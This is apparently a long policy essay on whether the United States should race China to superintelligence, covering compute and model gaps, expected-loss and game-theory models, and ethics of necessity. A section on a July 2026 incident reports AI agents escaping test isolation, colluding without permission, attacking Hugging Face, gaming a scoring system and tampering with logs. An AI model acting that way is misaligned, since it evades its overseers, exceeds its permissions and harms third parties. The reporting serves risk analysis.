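Firmness can deter a rival instead of provoking it. Jervis, who did much to explain spirals, doubts that one caused the Cold War. In his 2001 article, he finds that Stalin was willing to exploit opportunities in Iran, Turkey and Korea, and that he approved the invasion of South Korea because he was sure the United States would not resist. Stalin held back mainly where he expected a strong Western response. Jervis finds it hard to see what could have made Stalin feel secure short of an American withdrawal from Western Europe. Concessions to such a rival would have been dangerous, and a clearer threat over Korea might have prevented a war.

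The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues, in the collection she and Miles Brundage contributed to, that a faster race to AGI could be safer. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how far the others have got. Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, but competitors who fear sabotage or theft have strong reasons to keep their best work secret.

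Jervis's own evidence points to a difference between seeking strength and seeking superiority. He finds that from the mid-1960s, leaders on both sides sought nuclear superiority mostly out of fear of falling behind, which sustained the security dilemma. Mutual security became possible only when each side was willing to give up the hope of superiority if the other did too. A country that threatens only to retaliate leaves its rival safe as long as the rival doesn't attack. If the country instead says it must win a permanent lead, its rival has no safe choice and gains nothing by showing restraint.

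Some ways of becoming stronger alarm rivals less than others. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. Their plan includes making the AI ecosystem more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. Preparing to counter those forces could still worry Beijing. But a power grid that can survive a cyberattack threatens nobody, and it gives a government more time to find out whether a rival's new model is dangerous.

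## What is known about China's position and aims

Outsiders know a fair amount about whether China could catch up in AI, because they can count chips and test models. They know much less about what China's leaders want. The further claim that China would dominate the world once it had caught up is a forecast about a technology nobody has built yet. American politicians often combine these claims in phrases such as "winning the race", but good evidence for one can be no evidence for another.

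### Computing power

China is furthest behind in computing power. Huawei's Horinger data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of the country's largest for AI, has about 7% as much capacity as the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*).

Cottier and Bye used satellite photographs to count and measure the cooling units on the campus. Because AI chips give off a lot of heat, the cooling units let them estimate how much power the machines inside could use. They left out one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. From Huawei's sales, they inferred which chips the other buildings probably held, then converted these into the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used American chip from 2022) that would do the same work. They estimated 81,000, with a 90% confidence interval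 from 36,000 to 141,000. The top of that range would be about an eighth of Colossus 2.

The gap in chip production is even wider. The research organisation Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million, and Nvidia's chips are about seven times as powerful by their specifications. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

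Estimates of America's lead in total computing power, such as Parrack's nine times and Rhodium Group's six, are much smaller than the 26-to-1 ratio between Nvidia's output and Huawei's. This is partly because Chinese companies also own Nvidia chips and rent others abroad, while Nvidia sells to the whole world.

China doesn't seem to be gaining in chips either. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of the chips Huawei makes this year depend on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled, and that the stockpile will run out by the end of the year. If Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

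China's computing capacity is still growing fast in absolute terms. Inner Mongolia's capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, according to People's Daily's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). US chip sales could also narrow the gap. CFR calculates that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until at least 2028.

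### How far behind the models are

The gap between models is much smaller. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, by Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. A recent estimate is shorter. On 3 December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

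Raschka measures a Chinese model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's files on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed, because this measure grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. People can therefore make the lag look smaller by measuring it on release day, or larger by waiting a few weeks.

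A Chinese model also rarely scores exactly the same as an American one. An analyst can compare it with the American model scoring just above or below it, which over- or underestimates the lag, or fit a smooth line through all the scores. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the smooth line.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about two months behind the American frontier. On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found a lag of about eight months. The size of the gap varied enormously from one test to another:

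| Test | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Published software problems | 81% | 74% |
| Unpublished software problems | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

The two models score the same on the mathematics contest partly because both are close to full marks. The difference between the two software tests is more informative, because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on problems that are already public.

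CAISI combines such results using item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. Each model gets an ability score and each task gets a difficulty score, and the model's chance of solving the task depends on the difference between the two. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had 10^(460/400), or about 14, times the odds. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

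Gaps expressed as percentages are much harder to interpret. Stanford University's AI index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", as MeriTalk (2026) reported. In June the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% and called it a record low, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The two evidently measured different things, and neither figure measures the lead in months.

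In July the news site Axios went further, with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a ranking of front-end coding. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described tests in which the British and American governments asked models to attack 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Both the assessment and the claim that America's lead was gone relied on only a few benchmarks.

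Readers may question CAISI's neutrality, because its parent agency, NIST, says its role includes helping to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". But it isn't obvious which result would suit CAISI, since a long lead would make American industry look good and a short one would make the race look more urgent. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar in hacking. In July it estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had released in October, and found it comparable to a Claude model from June. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

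China's publicly available models are probably three to eight months behind American ones, and the gap narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026. China has not caught up, although RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) expected it to do so that year. All these figures exclude models that developers have not released. If American companies hold back their best models for safety reasons, as Anthropic began to do on 30 November, the public gap will shrink even if Chinese developers make no progress.

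### How much of the progress is copied

Some of China's progress in models may come from distilling American ones. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and according to The Decoder, the weak hacking results of Moonshot's Kimi K3 fit the accusation. This is plausible because American developers try to block answers that would help hackers, which would leave fewer for a distilled model to learn from. But Kimi might also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into that skill.

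How much Chinese developers copy matters more for forecasting the gap than for assessing its current size. A developer that depends on distillation can stay a few months behind for as long as the leader keeps publishing, but it would have no one to copy if it overtook the leader. Kimi K3's high ranking in front-end coding is some evidence that Moonshot can do more than imitate, though that ranking depends on which results people prefer.

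### Use in industry

China may already lead in using AI in factories. Caixin Global's (2026) summary of Stanford's index lists robots among China's strengths, while the United States leads in private investment and the number of notable models. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2024, more than half the world's total and almost nine times the American number.

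Many of those robots repeat one fixed movement and need no AI, so the figure is better evidence of China's capacity to automate than of its lead in AI. China also benefits from cheap models. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI compared costs, and a model that is eight months behind may still be good enough to spot faulty parts in a factory.

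If most of AI's value comes from wide use, China's position is stronger than its chip supply suggests. But those gains come over years, as one factory after another adopts AI. China's rivals would have time to respond, which makes it hard to justify skipping safety tests now.

### What China is trying to do

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argues that China's government is not racing to superintelligence. He cites the government's AI+ plan, the absence of a centralised computing effort and cautious wording in the 15th Five-Year Plan. He has long worried about talk of a race. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) discussed how such talk could encourage people to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. That concern may make him quick to notice evidence that there is no race,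 so his evidence needs the same scrutiny as Nvidia's.

The AI+ plan of August 2025 focuses on adoption and never mentions AGI. It aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The party's recommendations for the Five-Year Plan have much the same emphasis. These documents are good evidence of what Beijing tells its ministries and provinces to do, and the targets affect where money goes because local officials compete to meet them. The documents are weaker evidence that China has no undisclosed AI program, since governments can keep such programs secret, as Roosevelt's did with the atomic bomb.

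The lack of a centralised computing effort is the most useful evidence that China is probably not in a desperate race for superintelligence. A crash programme would need to concentrate a great many chips, China's scarcest resource, in a few organisations. Cottier and Bye estimate that by August 2026 Horinger had taken only about 11% of the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold.

One recent plan points towards more concentration. DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The cluster would have the computing power of only about 80,000 H100s, roughly the same as Horinger, and DeepSeek may simply be a good customer. But if several more clusters like this went to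 the same company, Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument would be much weaker.

Chinese companies are more open about their ambitions than the government is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a beginning and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Such statements also attract investors and staff, as they do in California, but there is little reason to think that both men are pretending. A Chinese company could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability even if the government never decided to race for it. In January 2026, however, leading figures in the industry played down the prospect of pulling ahead soon, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

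The Chinese armed forces also want AI. China's 2019 defence white paper describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and the American example since then can only have increased their interest. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) recounts how American planners used existing AI models in February 2026 to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. An army can want faster targeting, better drones and stronger hacking tools without wanting superintelligence, so military interest is much better evidence of a contest over weapons than of a race to AGI.

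Beijing also treats its AI experts as a strategic asset. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Yet the government has let companies publish their best models for anyone to download, which suggests it does not expect those models to give it a decisive lead. The policy suits a country that is behind and wants customers, and Beijing could drop it if a Chinese developer moved ahead.

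The greatest weakness in Ó hÉigeartaigh's case is that aims can change quickly. The US government reversed its position on compulsory licensing within ten days in June, and Chinese leaders could change their aims just as abruptly if they saw American AI speeding up its own development. They could not change their supply of chips and memory as quickly, so they would need time to develop the capability to pursue a new aim.

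The evidence is strong that leading Chinese companies want AGI, and that the government wants self-reliance and wide use of AI. There is little public evidence that the government is racing to build superintelligence, and some good evidence that it has had other priorities.

### Whether China would dominate after catching up

Späth, whose analysis was part of a cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, gives a reason to fear Chinese success regardless of Beijing's current intentions. He writes that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China, and counts superior models, computing power and talent among the keys to global hegemony. But he also describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open models catch up with the most advanced ones within months. He applies this to smaller countries, for which models developed elsewhere can be good enough. American developers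 could also catch up with a leading Chinese developer, particularly if it kept publishing its models.

Matching the best American model would not by itself make China an equal power in AI, let alone a dominant one, because developers need chips to run a model as well as to train it. If Chinese engineers built or stole an equally good model but had a ninth of America's computing power, they could run only about a ninth as many copies to write software, design weapons or do AI research.

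The argument that China would dominate is stronger if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, but that would presumably also take a lot of computing power, which favours the United States. China would have to build better models than the United States, and keep doing so, with far fewer chips. A breakthrough in efficiency might make that possible, but there is no public evidence of one. The claim that China would dominate therefore has much weaker support than the claim that its models are close to American ones.

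### What outsiders cannot see

Analysts would probably notice a very large data centre, even if they missed a model. All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 would equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2. A secret project on the scale of the largest American site would need more than that, so it would have to rely heavily on Nvidia chips and would cause a noticeable shortage in China's supply. A smaller project would be much easier to hide.

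Computing power that Chinese companies rent is harder to trace than chips inside China. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds no public figure for how much they rent, though cloud providers may keep a private count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know what Chinese customers do with computing power unless it requires providers to check who their customers are. Without such checks, an estimate of China's computing power based on chips inside the country will be too low by an unknown amount.

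Outsiders also have difficulty telling what Chinese chips can do. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible and how close China is to training frontier models without any foreign hardware. If China can already do this, export controls slow it less than one would expect from the chip counts.

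The intentions of the few people at the top of the Communist Party are the hardest part of China's position to observe. Published plans were written for the officials who have to carry them out, and may not reveal what the leaders intend. Public evidence can't establish whether Xi Jinping wants China to reach superintelligence first, so Americans who are certain either way are claiming more than that evidence supports.

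## When racing would reduce the total risk

American officials have to decide how fast to develop AI without knowing how hard their rival is trying. Someone who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously could still choose to go faster. The fifth premise of an appeal to necessity is that the risky measure removes more risk than it adds, and anyone can test this by guessing a few probabilities.

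### The case for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of a year or two would be worth decades at today's pace. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He thinks such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and tiny drones could sabotage its missiles. Fearon doubts this. Aschenbrenner also fears that defeat would be permanent, because a dictator with an army of obedient robots would no longer have to worry about coups and revolts.

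He then argues that a lead would make America's own AI safer. With a two-month lead, Americans would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of development, but with two years they could "cash in" part of the lead, as he puts it, by stopping for six months at a critical moment or moving much of their computing power to alignment research. If he is right, racing early lowers both the chance that China wins and the chance that Americans lose control of their own AI.

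In September 2026, Chris Brose, president of the defence technology company Anduril, argued that a lead in AI may be "never recoverable" (quoted in Thiessen, 2026, *The AI danger that matters most?*, a *Washington Post* column). If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could have caught up by building more. But better AI helps to build better AI, so Brose expects a country that falls behind to stay behind. He wants developers to be "as careful about it as humanly possible" but not to slow down.

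Self-improvement alone doesn't make a lead grow. Suppose two developers each double their AI's capability every six months, and one started six months late. A year later, it is still six months behind and has half the leader's capability. The lead grows only if being ahead speeds up the leader's progress by more than copying speeds up the follower's. American developers have been ahead throughout, and AI has begun to speed up their research, yet Chinese models came closer between 2025 and mid-2026. Brose may be right about a later stage, but the record so far doesn't support him. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect a slower America to lose the race misread Beijing's capabilities.

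### Comparing the expected losses

Suppose that one of two countries will build superintelligence first. The country making the decision can win and lose control of its AI, the rival can win and lose control, or the rival can win, keep control and dominate everyone else. Losing control is equally bad whoever does it, because an escaped AI wouldn't stop at a border, so it counts as a loss of 1 in both cases. The comparison then needs four numbers:

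- *q* is the chance that the rival wins.
- *r* is the chance that the country loses control of its own AI if it wins.
- *s* is the chance that the rival loses control if it wins.
- *D* is how bad the rival's dominance would be, on a scale where catastrophe is 1.

A victory for the rival costs V = s + (1 − s)D. The total is:

Expected loss = qV + (1 − q)r

The numbers below are invented, with D set at 0.6.

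| | Slow | Fast | Fast, and the rival speeds up too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the rival wins (q) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Own chance of losing control (r) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rival's chance of losing control (s) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Loss if the rival wins (V) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| **Expected loss** | **0.233** | **0.201** | **0.260** |

If the rival doesn't react, racing can be the safer choice, even though it triples the country's chance of losing control if it wins. Going fast cuts the rival's chance of winning by 0.2, which lowers the total risk by 0.2V. It also raises the chance that the country wins and then loses control from 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035 to 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.135, which adds 0.10 to the total risk. So racing is safer only if V is above 0.5, which requires D to be above about 0.41.

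This condition is more demanding than it looks. If catastrophe means human extinction, a D of 0.41 means that certain domination by the rival would be as bad as a 41% chance that everyone dies. People disagree widely about how bad domination would be. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind", which implies a D close to zero. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implies a D above 1.

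D must also reflect the chance that the rival wins the race but dominates nobody. If superintelligence brought dominance only half the time, D would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and the expected losses would be about 0.18 for going fast and 0.16 for going slowly. Doubts about a decisive strategic advantage, such as Bauschard's, can therefore make going slowly the better choice even for someone who dreads Chinese rule.

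The rival can also react by hurrying, as in the security dilemma. In the last column, racing still makes the rival less likely to win than going slowly would, but because both countries are now hurrying, the loss rises to 0.26.

Aschenbrenner could object that r should fall in a race, because the leader can use its lead to work on safety. If that brought r down to 0.05, the loss from going fast would be only 0.111, if the rival didn't react. But American companies are also racing one another, so the country could use its lead this way only if they all stopped together or the government made them stop.

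### How competitors wear down safety

The example assumes that haste triples r. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) calculates how far teams would cut their precautions if each chose its own while taking the others into account.

In the model, each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity plays the same role as D, since at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability decides most races, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

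Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, both choose 0.5. Each then has a 25% chance of winning safely, compared with 50% if both took full precautions. But a team that took full precautions while its competitor stayed at 0.5 would win only 12.5% of the time.

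Their most surprising result is that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
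| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a competitor close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. At lower enmity, though, full public knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the third row.

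The model does not imply that American and Chinese developers should hide their progress. Its teams may lack information, but they never hold false beliefs, whereas the missile gap was a false belief that better information ended. Even in the model, a leader who knows that it is far enough ahead takes full precautions, and the danger comes from learning that a race really is close.

The teams also can't stop, sabotage one another or sign an agreement, and safety only slows them down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety for their AI to be effective at all. That would weaken the result, but mostly for the kinds of safety that customers notice. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries and joint projects, and persuading teams to merge.

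### Whether both sides would rather hold back

The two teams with μ = 1 are in a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both would be better off if both were careful, but each does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence is instead a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does and races only because it fears the other will.

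"The Manhattan Trap", by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the usual assumptions of people who favour racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. It argues that a race would be disastrous if those assumptions are true. The first danger is war, because a rival that understood the stakes might attack before the United States finished its project. A rival that didn't understand them would have no reason to attack, but then there would be no race to win. The United States could try to hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that hard. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

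They also expect control to be hardest in the case racers have in mind. To beat every army and every other AI system, an AI would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. If the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

The expected-loss formula leaves out the war and the coup. In the example, raising the risk of a catastrophic war by four percentage points would cancel the advantage of going fast.

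In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect.

Aschenbrenner has a good reply, which is that a safety treaty is "fanciful" because governments that took the danger seriously would also see how much they could gain by breaking out of it. The payoff of 2 for racing alone is the hardest number in the illustration to justify. A country whose rival had really stopped would be under no pressure to rush, so it could build superintelligence slowly and carefully. If it could also hide the work until it was finished, racing alone might be worth more than 10, and the trust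 dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends on inspectors catching a breakout early. They expect the size of the data centres to make this possible, but admit that inspection would become harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with far less computing power.

They also describe a case in which, on their own assumptions, a government would be right to race. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't. It also regards any Chinese success as equal to catastrophe, so D = 1 in the formula and racing halves the expected loss. If D were 0.4 and China had the same 10% chance of losing control, holding back would be slightly better, with an expected loss of 0.092 against 0.10 for racing.

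Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from a prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs one argument at a time:

| What happens | Racers' view | Counting the risks of a race | Doubting that the winner dominates | Counting the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
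| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They assign a race a lower payoff for both sides because they see five largely separate ways it could end in catastrophe. Misaligned AI could take over, people could misuse aligned AI, a rival could start a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions could cause society to collapse, or people could gradually hand power to AI systems until they could not take it back. If each had a 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be 14%, and solving alignment completely would lower it only to 11%. A race also leaves less time for alignment research. If developers go twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. A test that reveals a danger is also of little use if competitive pressure keeps the developer from stopping.

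By the last column, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs also form a trust dilemma. But restraint is a country's better choice only if the chance that the other will hold back is more than one in three, which is three times what Katzke and Futerman's numbers require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying much on anything but the order of the payoffs. We can tell from that order that mutual restraint could last, but not how much trust or inspection it would take.

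Advocates of racing can reply that alignment research also needs powerful models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing down would delay safety progress as well as the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument fairly and answer that laws, treaties and institutions don't develop faster when models improve. Their answer is convincing for misuse and war, but less so for loss of control, where a month of research with a much better model might achieve more than a month with today's models.

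The most serious gap is that they take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, which many racers believe about China. If the rival's behaviour is fixed, the example with D = 0.6 favours racing. They answer that no rival is certain to race, and that restraint makes a rival less likely to do so. If going slowly also opened up some chance of an agreement that cut the expected loss to 0.05, that chance would have to be about 18% before going slowly became the better choice. Amodei, who wants such an agreement, thinks the chances of a global pause are "very low". A milder deal that only slowed the rival would also help.

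*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. All these arguments depend on what leaders believe about the danger. Whatever the real payoffs are, a president who thinks that warnings about AI concern "things that won't happen" will see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, or simply as a prize to be won.

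### If China is not racing yet

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a race could end in defeat, war or a loss of control, and they don't see how Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" would prevent all three. They argue that China would have to do nothing while the United States built a weapon that could disarm it. The United States would then have to force China to accept its safety rules, or overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. An American monopoly might also help a dictator at home. And the plan works only if the American government wants to use its lead to improve safety, while they find that the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment. The alignment controls in the White House accord are some evidence against that last point, though they aren't binding.

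They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, so by racing, the United States could create the competitor it meant to beat. In the example, that would move the United States from the middle column of the table to the last one.

But listing the dangers of a race doesn't show that slowing down is less dangerous. If China did race, a slower America would be more likely to lose, and Chinese developers could still lose control of their AI. Only the danger of war would clearly shrink. The argument by Rendall and his co-authors therefore depends on their reading of China's aims, and those aims could change faster than American companies could make up lost time.

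Their practical advice is less vulnerable to this objection. They recommend sharing alignment research even with a rival, because no country gains when another loses control. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the example, research that cut the rival's chance of losing control from 0.15 to 0.05 would reduce the loss a little at either speed. But some alignment methods also make models more useful, so sharing them could raise the rival's chance of winning.

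Better security could do more. Aschenbrenner himself thinks that China could steal American algorithms or finished models, and he wants the laboratories locked down. A speaker in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put the American lead at six to nine months and guessed that it would be about 18 months without distillation. If protection against theft and copying cut the rival's chance of winning by a third at either speed, the expected loss would be 0.184 for going fast and 0.172 for going slowly, so the same fear of China would be a reason to go slowly.

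### What the Hugging Face attack reveals

The best recent evidence on r comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. About 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

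The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In Greenblatt's summary, the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring system into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. They were apparently trying to understand how the scoring worked. Readers of the report on LessWrong noticed that at least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

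This makes it hard to argue that r is close to zero. The agents got around their isolation, cooperated without permission and tried to interfere with the records people would use to check on them. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside a test environment, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

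But the attack doesn't show whether r is 0.05 or 0.15. OpenAI had set the agents a hacking test, and they were trying to get a better score, which is very different from seeking power. Anthropic searched its records after the attack and found three cases in 141,006 tests in which its model Claude had broken into a real company. *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026) points out that Anthropic had told Claude it was cut off from the internet, so it treated the companies as part of the game. Cain wrote that nobody was accusing these machines, or OpenAI's, of rebelling. His article came out more than two weeks before the investigators published their report, and "part of the game" is a poor explanation for tampering with logs. Even so, nobody can use three break-ins in 141,006 tests to calculate the probability that a far more capable system would escape for good.

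The cause is also unknown. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants fuller investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The records are not fully reliable, since 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

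Even a precise estimate of r wouldn't settle whether to race, because the comparison depends mostly on how much speed increases r. Suppose the attack persuaded someone that advanced AI is harder to control everywhere, and they raised both values of r and the rival's s by 0.10. With D still at 0.6, the expected losses would be 0.295 for going fast and 0.315 for going slowly, so racing would still be better. If only the fast value of r rose by 0.10, the losses would be 0.291 and 0.233, and going slowly would be clearly better.

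The investigators' findings don't show which of these is closer to the truth. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months earlier, which suggests that more caution might have helped. But OpenAI's closest competitors are American, so any haste may have had little to do with China.

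## What ethics and law require of a plea of necessity

Even if every number in it is right, a comparison of expected losses does not settle whether a government may impose the risk on people who never agreed to it. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued about when danger excuses conduct that is normally forbidden. They mostly had wars and broken treaties in mind, so their standards apply to AI only by analogy, but those standards are stricter and more exact than any that politicians have offered.

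### Supreme emergency

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argues that armies may not deliberately kill civilians except in a *supreme emergency*. The danger must be both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind".

Walzer noticed that people at war rarely agree on how serious a danger is, so they tend to judge it only by how close it is. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin wrote that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that whether this is justified depends on what defeat would mean, such as the loss of a border district or the murder of millions. He recommends "a wary disbelief of wartime rhetoric".

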